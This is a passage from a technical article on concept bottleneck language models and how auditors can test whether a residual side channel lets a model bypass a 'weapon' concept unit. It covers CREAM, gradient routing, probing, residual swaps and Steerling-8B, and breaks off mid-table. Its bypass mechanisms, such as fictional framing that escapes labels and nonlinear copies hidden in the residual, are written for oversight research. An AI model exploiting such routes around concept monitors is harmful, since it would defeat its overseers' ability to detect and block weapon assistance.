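A developer who keeps a residual can still train the model to manage without it. CREAM, the model in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, removes the whole side channel from a random share p of training steps. On average, training then minimises

p · L_Y(f(ĉ, 0), y) + (1 − p) · L_Y(f(ĉ, r), y)

plus the concept loss. The table compares CREAM with versions trained with no side channel. The last column is the concepts' estimated share of the model's predictive power, where 1 means that the side channel contributes nothing.

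| Task | Accuracy with side channel | Accuracy without | Concepts' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, incomplete concepts | 92.4% | 57.1% | 0.80 |
| Clothing, complete concepts | 92.4% | 92.3% | 0.94 |
| Bird species | 72.9% | 71.1% | 0.96 |
| Smiling faces | 80.0% | 81.0% | 0.98 |

Where the concepts are nearly sufficient, CREAM makes little use of the side channel, and a user could switch it off with little loss of accuracy. In the first row, T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all count as "tops", so the concepts can't separate them and the side channel has to. It adds 35 percentage points of accuracy even though the concepts' share is 0.80, so a high share doesn't mean that the side channel is unimportant.

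On this task, CREAM stayed close to the accuracy of an unrestricted network even when p was 0.99. This shows that dropout does little to restrict what the side channel can do when it is present. A flexible final layer can learn one rule for when r is present and another for when it is missing, and p only changes how often each rule gets trained.

CREAM's final layer is usually linear, which helps somewhat because it uses the same concept weights with and without r. Training without r pushes these weights towards values that work on their own, so a full copy of a concept in r would count that concept twice. But r can still correct a unit's mistakes. If the weapon unit misses a fictional request, r can raise the logits of the instructions, and the model can learn to do this in the 1% of training steps that include r.

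Dropout on individual units can instead be used to stop the residual from memorising training examples. Espinosa Zarlenga used it for this purpose in a scene-recognition task with only about 20 examples per class, switching off 75% of the free units at random during training.

Debot and Marra argue that making a model use its concepts as much as possible is a weaker goal than making it depend as little as possible on the side channel, r. A model can do the first and still use r heavily. They therefore penalise the difference between the model's predictions with r active and with r shut off. The penalty is an average, so a large difference on a few weapon requests raises it only slightly.

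They also point out that a simple final layer may need the side channel r even if the concepts are complete. For example, a linear layer can't compute the exclusive-or of two concepts, so r has to supply the result. Simplifying the final layer to make it easier to read can therefore make the model depend more on r, which isn't interpretable.

### Choosing where the network stores what it learns

Gradient masks offer another kind of control. Training normally adjusts every weight that affected the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of these adjustments depending on the training example. If G(v) is the gradient of the loss at a point v in the network, their method computes it as

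G(v) = Σ_u α_vu · G(u) · ∂u/∂v

where the sum runs over the points u that v feeds into. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 blocks that path for the current example. The masks apply only while the network learns and don't change how it computes its output.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to encode handwritten digits as 32 numbers, directing the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of the encoding and 5 to 9 to the second. They then trained a separate decoder on the second half alone. This decoder could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4, so the second half lacked most of the information about those digits.

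Cloud and colleagues also trained a language model so that what it learned from predicting the word "California" was stored in a single entry of its internal state. Adding a number to that entry then steered the model towards text about California. The entry also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the masks had not covered those words. The paper calls this absorption. It could help with missing labels, because a weapon unit might absorb disguised requests that annotators overlooked. But the unit might also absorb harmless chemistry, and it would then no longer represent only weapons.

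In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much knowledge ends up outside the weights assigned to it. They trained models on English and Spanish stories and reserved a small set of weights for Spanish. Examples labelled as Spanish could change only those weights, while unlabelled examples could change any weight. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero and tested how well the models still predicted Spanish.

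They define leakage in terms of training data, which is different from leakage in a concept unit. In one run, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.965/144, or about 0.007. For their largest model in this test (64 million parameters), leakage was between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models. If the developer instead removes the labelled Spanish text before training, the leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the labels missed.

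Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested harder subjects, including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and gave each one a removable module. With half of the training data unlabelled, a model without the relevant modules still predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model after 60% of its training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model after 85%. Some of this remaining ability was general skill with language, so these percentages are not comparable with the Spanish leakage figures. The method also let half of the training batches on the labelled subjects update the shared weights, so those weights learned from these subjects directly. Roland and colleagues add that clean separation may be impossible when harmful and useful abilities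 overlap substantially.

The main advantage for an overseer is that removing a module doesn't depend on recognising a dangerous request. If the model no longer knows how to build a weapon, it is less able to help with one, even if the residual carries the user's purpose. But gradient masks control which weights learn from which examples, not what a new prompt puts into r. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to remain vulnerable when a user supplies the dangerous information in the prompt. The model could then use that information, and the residual could still carry the user's purpose past the weapon unit.

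## Testing a trained model for a bypass

None of these training methods guarantees a model without a bypass, so an auditor has to test the result. Suppose the auditor can read and overwrite the model's internal values and has a set of prompts, half of them weapon requests, with reliable labels for s. The auditor can check whether the residual r contains information about s, and then whether the output depends on that information.

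### Reading s from the residual

The auditor trains a probe on the residuals of some prompts and tests it on others. For each test prompt, the probe gives the true value of s a probability q(s | r). Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(s | r). Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, derive from this number the same bound on mutual information that applies to an adversary's loss. If p(s | r) is the true probability, then

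cross-entropy = E[ −log₂ p(s | r) ] + E[ log₂ ( p(s | r) / q(s | r) ) ]

= H(s | r) + KL(p ‖ q)

The KL term is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least H(s | r). Since I(r; s) = H(s) − H(s | r), it follows that

I(r; s) ≥ H(s) − cross-entropy

If s has two equally likely values, H(s) is 1 bit, so a cross-entropy of 0.9 bits means that r contains at least 0.1 bit of information about s, apart from sampling error.

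A failed probe, like a failed adversary, does not show that the information is absent, because a cross-entropy of 1 bit gives a lower bound of zero. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, recall the example of an encrypted document. It contains as much information about its topic as the plain text does, but no practical probe could extract the topic without the key.

An accurate probe can fail to give a useful lower bound if it is overconfident. Suppose a probe is right on 80% of prompts but always gives its answer a probability of 99.9%. Its cross-entropy is 1.99 bits, so the bound is negative. If the auditor lowers the probe's confidence to 80%, the cross-entropy drops to 0.72 bits and the bound rises to 0.28 bits.

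Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. Their argument also implies that if every prompt produces a different internal state, that state contains all the information in the prompt. This applies even to a residual that differs between prompts only in the tenth decimal place, because someone could in principle use it to look up the prompt and then read s from the prompt. A residual made of many continuous numbers without added noise therefore probably can't be exactly independent of s.

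The auditor can instead measure how much information a network could use. Hewitt and colleagues do this by fixing a family of probes and taking the lowest cross-entropy any probe in the family can reach. For an audit, the family should be at least as flexible as the layers that read r. Otherwise the model may be able to use information that the probes miss.

### Probing the residual with the other units

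A probe on r alone misses the split, in which r and an unrelated concept reveal s only in combination. Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues propose, can detect it. The auditor trains one probe on r together with ĉ_o, the concept units other than the weapon unit, and a second on ĉ_o with zeros in place of r. The difference between their cross-entropies estimates how much information r adds about s. Both probes have to exclude the weapon unit, because if that unit is accurate, even an exact copy of s in r adds nothing.

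In the split, adding r lowers the cross-entropy from 1 bit to 0 only if the probe is nonlinear, so the linear probes that Hewitt and colleagues used in their experiments would miss this drop.

Conditional probing also avoids underestimating what r adds to the concept units, which can happen when separate probes on the two are compared. A residual might carry the user's purpose only on the prompts where the concept units miss it. A probe on that residual alone would do worse than one on the concept units, even though the residual holds the information they lack. Hewitt and colleagues found a mild version of this in the language model ELMo. They estimated how much information its second layer held about a word's part of speech beyond what the word itself reveals. Subtracting separate probe scores gave 0.16 bits, while conditional probing gave 0.20.

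However, the difference between two cross-entropies is not a lower bound on the information r adds about s. Pimentel and colleagues point out that each cross-entropy can exceed the true uncertainty by an unknown amount, so the difference can be too high or too low. For example, suppose the true uncertainty about s is 0.80 bits with or without r. If the probe without r reaches only 0.85 bits and the probe with r reaches 0.80, the auditor will conclude that r adds 0.05 bits when it adds nothing.

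A careful choice of test prompts restores the bound. If the auditor matches every weapon request with a harmless prompt that has the same readings on the other units, those readings reveal nothing about s. Then H(s | ĉ_o) is 1 bit by construction, and a single probe on r and ĉ_o proves that

I(r; s | ĉ_o) ≥ 1 − cross-entropy

With graded units, the auditor can match only rounded readings, so the bound is conditional on those, not the exact readings. Interventions work only if r also contains no information about the weapon unit's own reading. The auditor can test this by repeating the procedure with ŝ as the target and including s in the inputs to both probes.

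### Swapping the residual

The auditor can test whether the model uses what a probe finds in r by replacing the residual from one prompt (the base) with the residual from another prompt (the source) that has a different value of s. The concept layer is kept from the base. If the base is a harmless chemistry question and the reply turns into weapon instructions, the residual may have carried s to the output.

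A swap also brings in the source's tone, vocabulary and everything else in r. The auditor therefore needs a control swap in which the source has the same s as the base. A change that occurs more often when s differs than in the control is evidence of a bypass.

Both kinds of source must match the base on the other concept units. In the split, r = s XOR k, and the final layer recovers s by combining r with the base's k. If the source's k is random, the recovered s flips on half of the swaps, whether or not the two prompts differ in s, so comparing against the control would hide the entire bypass. If k matches, the recovered s flips exactly when the two prompts differ in s.

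The direction of the swap matters too, because a final layer can combine the weapon unit with a copy of s in several ways. The table shows whether each test changes the reply when the unit and the copy are both accurate.

| The model gives instructions when | Weapon request's residual put into a harmless prompt | Harmless residual put into a weapon request | Unit set to 0 on a weapon request | Unit set to 1 on a harmless prompt |
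|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unit is 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The copy is 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Either is 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Both are 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

If either the unit or the copy in r is enough for the model to give weapon instructions, resetting the unit won't stop them. An auditor who swaps residuals only into weapon requests will also miss the copy, because the output won't change. If the model needs both, resetting the unit stops the instructions, but the output still depends on r. Swapping residuals in both directions between weapon requests and other requests reveals the copy in either case.

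*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) provides a scale for such changes, the total effect T. T is the change in the output when the source replaces the whole input, measured in log odds, for instance between a token that begins a set of instructions and one that begins a refusal. If a swap covers every route from the input to the output, its effect must be exactly T. An auditor can therefore swap the concept layer and the residual together and check whether the effect is T. If it isn't, information is reaching the output by some other route.

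Tanyel and Ayvaz also prove that if a state is split into orthogonal parts, the effect of swapping the whole state is, to first order, the sum of the effects of swapping each part. Concept units and residual units in separate positions are orthogonal parts, so the result applies to them. Suppose T is 6. If swapping the concept layer alone has an effect of 2, the residual accounts for about 4. If swapping the concept layer has an effect of 8, the residual accounts for about -2, which means it partly cancels the concept layer's effect. A strong response to the concept layer therefore doesn't show that the residual is inactive. The sum can be far off when the parts interact strongly, as in the last two rows of the table.

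Swapping the whole residual makes a better reference than training a method to find the direction in r that carries s, because the swap involves no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz show how a trained method can mislead in their study of distributed alignment search, which learns which part of a state to swap to produce a chosen output. In a small language model that completed film reviews, swapping one learned direction just before the output changed the answer by 3 T, three times as much as replacing the whole review. Inside the networks they tested, the method also found effects in places where swapping the whole state had no significant effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the method to match a target effect instead of rewarding ever larger ones.

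Setting the weapon unit by hand tests whether the model's behaviour follows the unit. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, a poor response to true concept values indicates leakage, but a good response doesn't rule it out. For example, Espinosa Zarlenga's bird classifier became more accurate when people corrected its concepts, even though it had 500 free units.

### States that no prompt produces

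Swaps can create internal states that never occur in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for swaps of individual coordinates. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, combining the horizontal position of (1, 0) with the vertical position of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Some swaps will produce states outside the natural range unless that range is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

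Combining one prompt's residual with another prompt's concept layer is a swap of this kind. The result is guaranteed to stay within the natural range only if every residual can occur with every concept reading. If r is a copy of an accurate weapon unit, the only natural pairs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so any swap that could expose the copy must create an unnatural state.

Whether this matters depends on what the auditor wants to show. Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless divergence, which doesn't affect later computation, from pernicious divergence, which activates pathways that normal inputs don't use. Such a pathway can produce a false positive when the auditor is checking whether s bypasses the weapon unit in the untouched model. But an overseer who resets the weapon unit creates the same kind of state, so an auditor checking whether resets work has to test the model in that state.

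*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score replies), checks for unusual states using Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much states normally vary in each direction. By default, it flags any distance above 2. The library compares each component only with its own normal distribution, so a residual from a real prompt could pass even when paired with concept-layer values that never occur with it. An auditor should instead fit one distribution to the concept layer and residual together. The threshold must also rise with the number of dimensions, because typical states from a 500-dimensional Gaussian lie at a distance of about 22 from the mean.

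### Published measures of leakage

Swaps test individual prompts, whereas several published measures summarise a whole model. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Leakage is the information that the concept scores add about the task label y once the true concepts are known. One way to measure it is to build a decision tree from the true concepts, then try to divide each of its final groups further using the graded scores. The resulting drop in uncertainty about y is the group's leakage.

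In one test, a model had to recognise the digits 6, 8 and 9 from their length, thickness and width. When the concept predictor had learned from concept labels alone, graded scores could divide only three of the 15 groups. The largest leak from a single division was 0.23 bits, and accuracy in that group rose from 45% to 58%. With jointly trained scores, the same group leaked 0.97 bits and accuracy reached 81%. The breakdown by group would help an auditor see where a leak occurs. But the method sets a minimum group size, so it could miss a leak confined to a handful of weapon requests.

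*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) estimates the same quantity with two classifiers. One predicts y from the true concepts, and the other also gets the concept scores. The estimate is the difference between their cross-entropies. Some estimates were negative, although the quantity itself cannot be. Boosted decision trees gave the most reliable results and random forests the least reliable. Almost all the tests used synthetic data, in which the researchers controlled the amount of leakage.

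An auditor can adapt this measure by replacing y with s and excluding the weapon unit. The measure then becomes I(s; ĉ_o | c_o), which must be zero for clean units.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* compares each unit with its own concept. Its concepts-task leakage score for unit i is

CTL_i = max( 0, [ I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y) ] / H(y) )

A companion score measures whether two units reveal more about each other than their true concepts do:

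ICL_ij = max( 0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i) H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i) H(c_j)) )

These scores can distinguish models that look identical by ordinary measures. On one set of synthetic images, two models had perfect concept and task accuracy. When the true concepts were inserted, one matched the accuracy of a classifier trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. The leakage scores correctly identified which model leaked more. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the average CTL score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

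An average can hide a serious leak in one unit. If one unit in 1,000 has a CTL of 0.5 and the rest have zero, the average is 0.0005. The scores also cover only single units and pairs, so they can miss information that appears only in larger combinations.

### Measuring reliance on the residual

A separate residual needs its own measure. Debot and Marra define the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) as the share of inputs on which the model makes the same prediction with its normal residual and with one cut off from the input:

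SIS = P( ŷ_normal = ŷ_cut )

Their training penalty, which targets the same difference, let developers choose how much accuracy to give up for a higher score, and the loss was sometimes small. One linear model that judged whether people in photographs were young was 84.75% accurate with the penalty and 84.94% accurate without it. The penalty also shifted much of the final layer's weight from the residual to named concepts such as grey hair. Randomly dropping the residual during training improved the score less.

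A low SIS doesn't necessarily indicate a bypass, since a language model also needs the residual for grammar. An auditor could count only changes between helping and refusing, but a high score would still be inconclusive because it records only the final prediction. If the normal residual raises the probability of helping from 51% to 99%, the score doesn't change.

The choice of replacement also matters. For models trained without the penalty, Debot and Marra replaced embedding residuals with their average over the training data, which may itself be a state that no input produces.

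### What 3,000 unchanged outputs prove

Suppose the auditor makes n independent swaps and the model never switches between helping and refusing. If the true rate of such switches were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 swaps, the limit is about 0.1%. Getting it down to one in a million would take about 3 million swaps.

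When some outputs do change, the auditor needs a different formula. Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality for SIS:

P( |measured SIS − true SIS| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With 1,000 inputs, this gives a 95% margin of 4.3 percentage points, so a measured score of 60% means a true score between about 56% and 64%. Debot and Marra give 58% to 62% for this example, but that 2-point margin would require about 4,600 inputs.

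Both calculations assume independent tests. If the auditor pairs each of 60 base prompts with 50 residuals, the 3,000 results may depend mainly on those 60 prompts. In the worst case, the limit is about 5% instead of 0.1%.

The limit also applies only to the distribution the auditor sampled prompts from. Suppose the bypass occurs only with one unusual phrasing, which appears in one weapon request in 10,000. There is a 74% chance that none of 3,000 randomly chosen requests uses it. The auditor could test 3,000 examples of that phrasing separately, but only after thinking of it. On ordinary traffic, SIS can miss a rare bypass for the same reason that average accuracy can.

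Once the model is in use, the mix of prompts will change. If no kind of prompt becomes more than 50 times as common as it was in the test, the rate of switches is at most 50 times the original limit, or 5%. The test gives no limit for kinds of prompts it didn't include. Users who want weapon instructions will also look for phrasings that work, which could make a rare bypass common.

### What a proof about the weights would need

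A proof about the network's weights would have to cover every permitted input instead of a sample. One approach is to limit how much any residual can do. Suppose the final layer is linear, and the log odds between an instruction-giving token and a refusal token depend on r through the dot product w·r. If the model caps the length of r at B, then for any two residuals r and r′ and any fixed concept readings,

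| w·r − w·r′ | ≤ 2B ‖w‖

With B = 1 and ‖w‖ = 0.5, changing the residual can shift the log odds by at most 1, which multiplies or divides the odds by no more than about 2.7. This limit holds for every prompt, including untested phrasings, and requires no labels for s.

But the cap applies to each token separately, so small shifts can add up over a long reply. The cap also limits the residual's legitimate influence on the choice between those tokens. And the calculation doesn't rule out s reaching the output through concept units that aren't clean, because it holds the concept readings fixed.

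A less restrictive proof would let r affect the output as long as the effect didn't depend on s. It would have to cover the layers that compute r from the prompt as well as the final layer. It would also need an exact rule for which prompts have s = 1, and nobody has one for "seeks help with a weapon". A developer could use a classifier's labels as the rule, but the proof wouldn't cover dangerous requests that the classifier misses.

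## Steerling-8B: a concept layer in an 8-billion-parameter language model

Anyone can run these tests on Steerling-8B, because Guide Labs has published the model's weights. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced the release in February, and Madsen and colleagues described the design and training in June. The model divides its internal state among 33,732 labelled concepts, 101,196 discovered ones and a leftover term. It averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 60.0% for Llama 3 8B, which was trained with about 16 times as much compute.

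Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model that generates text one block of 64 tokens at a time. Each block starts blank, and the model fills in its positions over several steps, in any order. At each step, a 32-layer transformer computes an internal state h of 4,096 numbers for every position. The concept module then splits h into parts, and the final layer scores the possible tokens.

### Labels from a smaller model

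The training text consists of about 11 billion chunks, most around 150 tokens long. That is far too many for people to label, so Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag a sample of 44 million, then grouped the 14 million distinct tags into a library of concepts. To label the rest, they trained an annotator model built on a 0.6-billion-parameter network.

About 33,606 of the concepts are topics, about 80 describe tone, 38 describe references to demographic groups, and only 8 are "alignment-relevant". Some topics may well cover weapons, but s depends on what the user wants, which a topic doesn't specify. A unit for explosives, for example, should respond to a chemistry lecture as well as to a bomb recipe.

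To check the labels, the team had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how clearly each assigned concept was present in its chunk. The annotator's labels averaged 2.94, and concepts derived directly from the tags averaged 3.50. In a separate study, people who saw the words typical of a concept rated the library's name for it at 3.98 and names written by other people at 3.50, so the library's names seem good. Neither check measures how many labels the annotator missed, and missed labels matter most to an overseer. The annotator can also assign only a limited number of concepts to each chunk, so some labels are missing by design.

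These misses are unlikely to be random, because the same small annotator network labels the whole corpus. Steerling-8B is more than ten times as large as the annotator and may recognise disguised weapon requests that the annotator misses. Earlier examples showed that patterned label errors, rather than random ones, let a bypass carry over to new prompts.

### An exact sum that filters nothing

Each labelled concept i has an activation k_i between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from h, and a learned direction K_i. The labelled part of the state is k̂ = Σ k_i K_i. The discovered part û has the same form, and the leftover is ε = h − k̂ − û. The final layer is linear, so the logit of token y splits into three terms:

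ℓ_y = k̂ᵀW_y + ûᵀW_y + εᵀW_y

The first term splits further into one contribution per concept, k_i K_iᵀW_y. These contributions are exact, with no approximation. However, adding the three parts gives

k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

Madsen and colleagues note that the state passed to the final layer is exactly h when the residual is kept. So in normal use, the released model computes the same logits from h as an ordinary language model with the same final layer. The concept module lists what h contains without removing anything.

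This identity also means that if an overseer sets the weapon unit to 0 and the software then recomputes ε, the logits stay the same, because ε grows by exactly what the overseer removed. For the reset to work, the software must keep ε and û at their old values. The logit of y then changes by −k_i K_iᵀW_y, which an auditor can calculate without running the model again.

That is an advantage over most networks. For example, suppose the log odds of starting a set of instructions rather than a refusal are 2.0, and the weapon unit contributes 0.3 of that. Resetting the unit lowers the log odds to 1.7, which still makes instructions about 5.5 times as likely as a refusal, so the auditor knows immediately that the reset won't be enough. Other units may also raise the log odds, since at most 4,096 of the 33,732 concept directions could be at right angles to one another.

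Removing ε would make the layer more restrictive. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design without ε, which passed only k̂ + û to the final layer. Madsen and colleagues compared the two designs in models with about 1.5 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, the version without ε scored about 0.31 and the version with ε scored 0.36. Guessing among the four endings gives 0.25, so the model without ε lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. They kept ε for this reason.

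Yet Guide Labs reports that removing ε from the finished 8-billion-parameter model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is compatible with the earlier result because the small model was trained entirely without ε, while the large one was trained with ε and had it removed some of the time. The large model's result suggests that ε matters little for average performance, but the test kept û, which is also a path around the labelled units.

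The leftover, ε, can't easily shrink to zero, because the team built all 101,196 discovered directions from 256 shared ones to save memory. As a result, û can vary in only 256 of the state's 4,096 dimensions. Anything outside those dimensions that k̂ doesn't account for ends up in ε.

### Four losses and a gap

Madsen and colleagues train the model to minimise

L_LM + λ_concept L_concept + λ_rec L_rec + λ_indep L_indep

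with all three weights set to 1 in pretraining. L_LM measures how well the model predicts the missing tokens. As long as the module uses its own predictions and keeps ε, this loss doesn't depend on how the module divides h, since any change in k̂ or û cancels against ε. The division therefore has to come from the other three losses and from two training procedures, residual dropout and teacher forcing.

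The concept loss compares each unit with its label. Labels apply to whole chunks, so the model first combines a unit's activations k_t over all the tokens t in a chunk:

k_chunk = 1 − Π (1 − k_t)

This is the probability that the concept appears at least once, if the tokens are treated as independent. An activation of only 0.02 at each of 150 tokens gives a chunk probability of 0.95. An overseer who checks tokens one at a time could therefore see low readings throughout a chunk where the model has detected the concept. The overseer should combine the readings the same way training does.

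The reconstruction loss trains û to match h − Σ c_i K_i, where c_i is the label for concept i. In other words, the discovered part learns whatever the labels don't account for. This works well for grammar and word choice, but it also applies to missed labels. Suppose h contains one unit of the weapon direction K_w whenever the user wants a weapon, and the annotator misses every request framed as fiction:

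| Prompt | Weapon label | K_w in h | Accounted for by the label | Left for û to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weapon request | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fictional weapon request | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless story | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On fictional requests, the concept loss trains the weapon unit to output 0, while the reconstruction loss trains û to carry the user's purpose. So the objective favours a bypass on the requests that the annotator missed.

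The independence loss is meant to keep û from duplicating k̂ by penalising the squared covariances between them, but it has almost no effect in this case. If open and fictional weapon requests each make up one prompt in 10,000, the covariance between the unit and the purpose in û is −0.00000001. The penalty compares û with the model's own concept readings, so it can't detect information that those readings lack.

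Residual dropout removes ε at random, at a rate of 0.1 during pretraining and 0.3 later, which pushes the model to rely on k̂ and û. Teacher forcing replaces k̂ with the version computed from the labels. This is meant to limit leakage, since the final layer can't learn to use extra information in a unit's activation when the label has replaced that activation. The probability of replacement falls from 1 to 0.5 during pretraining, then to 0 by the end of mid-training, a shorter second stage on 150 billion tokens.

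In small models, letting the probability of teacher forcing fall to 0 during pretraining made concepts' top tokens match their names less well, lowering the match score from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5. Teacher forcing therefore helps keep the labelled directions meaningful. But like the random interventions described earlier, it inserts labels whether or not they are correct.

The developers also sometimes replace û with its target, h − Σ c_i K_i. When they make both replacements, the two parts add up to h even without ε, so the final layer again receives all of h.

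### How the two parts became entangled

The independence loss stayed near zero for the first two thirds of pretraining, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues point to two changes in the training schedule. By then, most of the text was masked, and the model relied more on its own concept predictions and less on labels. Their explanation is plausible, but their evidence is that the timing matches, which doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. The small-scale tests had shown no sign of the problem, so a developer can't assume that a separation achieved in a small model will hold in a large one.

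They also found a weakness in the penalty itself. During mid-training, û always comes from its own small network, so a penalty on û puts no pressure on the leftover. A simple case shows why this matters. Let h = (s, s) and k̂ = (s, 0), so that one copy of s lies outside the labelled part:

| Where the second copy goes | û | ε | Original penalty | Two-part penalty | Sum of the three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
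| Discovered part | (0, s) | (0, 0) | Positive | Positive | (s, s) |
| Leftover | (0, 0) | (0, s) | Zero | Positive | (s, s) |

The model could satisfy the original penalty by moving the copy from û to ε, and the output wouldn't change. The team therefore replaced it with

L_indep(û, k̂) + L_indep(ε, k̂)

and gave each term half of the original weight. If both terms reach zero, everything in h outside k̂ is uncorrelated with k̂, so a plain copy can't hide in either place.

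| Measure | Before mid-training | After mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 |
| Independence loss between û and k̂ (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 |
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Match between concepts and their tokens, out of 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 |

The independence loss fell by 19% but remained far above its level early in pretraining. Madsen and colleagues credit the two-part penalty, but mid-training also changed the masking, dropout rate and teacher forcing, and limited each token to its 32 strongest labelled concepts and 128 strongest discovered ones. In their small models, a final phase with similar schedule changes cut the loss by a factor of 3 to 10. The published measure also covers only û, so it doesn't show how well the new term worked on ε.

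A value of 1.546 is hard to interpret on its own. For B tokens and a state of d numbers, the loss equals (B − 1)/d² times the sum of the squared covariances. It therefore grows with batch size, and doubling û quadruples it without adding any information.

Copies of rare concepts also add very little to the sum of squared covariances. An exact copy of a fair bit adds 0.0625, while a copy of a bit that equals 1 on one token in 10,000 adds only about 0.00000001. The concept loss is similarly insensitive to rare concepts. If a concept appears in one chunk in 10,000, a unit that always predicts a probability of 0.0001 detects nothing, but its loss is only about 0.001.

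Detection looks good on average, as Guide Labs reports an AUC of 96.2% for labelled concepts on text held out from training. An overseer would still need the AUC for the weapon unit, measured on disguised requests and against correct labels.

### What concept contribution counts

Concept contribution is the share of a logit's absolute size that comes from concepts:

( |k̂ᵀW_y| + |ûᵀW_y| ) / ( |k̂ᵀW_y| + |ûᵀW_y| + |εᵀW_y| )

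A score of 0.876 may sound as if people can name what drives nearly 88% of each prediction. But the numerator includes the discovered concepts, which had no labels in training. Consider an invented prompt on which the model chooses between a token that begins a set of instructions and one that begins a refusal:

| Token | Labelled part | Discovered part | Leftover | Logit | Concept contribution |
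|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begins instructions | 0.2 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 0.875 |
| Begins a refusal | 0.2 | 6.8 | −1.0 | 6.0 | 0.875 |

The labelled concepts supply 0.2 of the total 8.0, or 2.5%, though the score is 0.875. The score also understates the leftover's effect on which token the model chooses. That choice depends on the difference between the tokens' logits, and in the table the labelled and discovered parts are the same for both tokens. The leftover alone makes instructions about 7.4 times as likely as a refusal, yet it counts for only an eighth of each logit in the score.

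An auditor can avoid both problems by computing the three parts for differences between logits and reporting each part separately. The architecture makes this easy because each part of a difference is also exact.

Discovered concepts are partly interpretable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* explains how to name one by finding the tokens that its direction favours most. If someone found a discovered concept that favoured words about explosives, an overseer could start to monitor it. But such a name describes how the concept affects the output, not which prompts activate it, and someone has to look for the concept among 101,196 candidates.

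Ismail and colleagues raised the concern that larger networks might have more capacity to route around a bottleneck. Across a roughly 30-fold range of training compute, Madsen and colleagues found encouraging trends, with concept contribution rising and the independence loss falling as compute increased. Steerling-8B had a lower independence loss than the trend predicted (1.55 against 2.19), but its concept contribution fell short (0.876 against 0.919). Both measures can miss a bypass, so these trends don't show whether larger models have fewer bypasses.

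Ismail and colleagues also trained probes to detect concepts and found that probes on the labelled part did better than probes on the residual. This shows that the labelled part holds information that is missing from the residual, or at least harder to read there, but the residual could still contain the concepts. For instance, if the AUCs were 0.96 on the labelled part and 0.90 on the residual, the residual would still reveal a great deal.

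### Why the company chose a linear penalty

Madsen and colleagues give a specific reason for penalising only linear dependence. The model adds its three parts together and the final layer is linear, so they consider linear independence the exact property that concept attribution requires. If the covariance between k̂ and û is zero, then for every token y

Cov( k̂ᵀW_y, ûᵀW_y ) = W_yᵀ Cov(k̂, û) W_y = 0

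The labelled and discovered contributions to a logit are then uncorrelated across many inputs, which helps in dividing the logit's variation between them without counting any of it twice.

Neither an exact sum nor zero covariance rules out a bypass. The three contributions add up to the logit whether or not the parts are independent, so the sum would be exact even if û contained a perfect copy of s. With zero covariance, û can still encode s nonlinearly, as an earlier example showed.

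The argument also covers only the final step. As in other transformers, a plan formed before the concept layer can still affect later text, here through the values that Steerling-8B stores from earlier blocks.

### Steering towards a concept

To steer the model towards a concept, Madsen and colleagues scale its direction K_c to length 1, multiply it by a chosen strength and add it to the internal state at every blank position. They do this in every layer from a chosen one onwards, so the change passes through much of the network before reaching the concept unit. A language model then rates how strongly the text expresses the concept and how well it reads, each from 0 to 2. The harmonic mean of the two scores is low if either is low.

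| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
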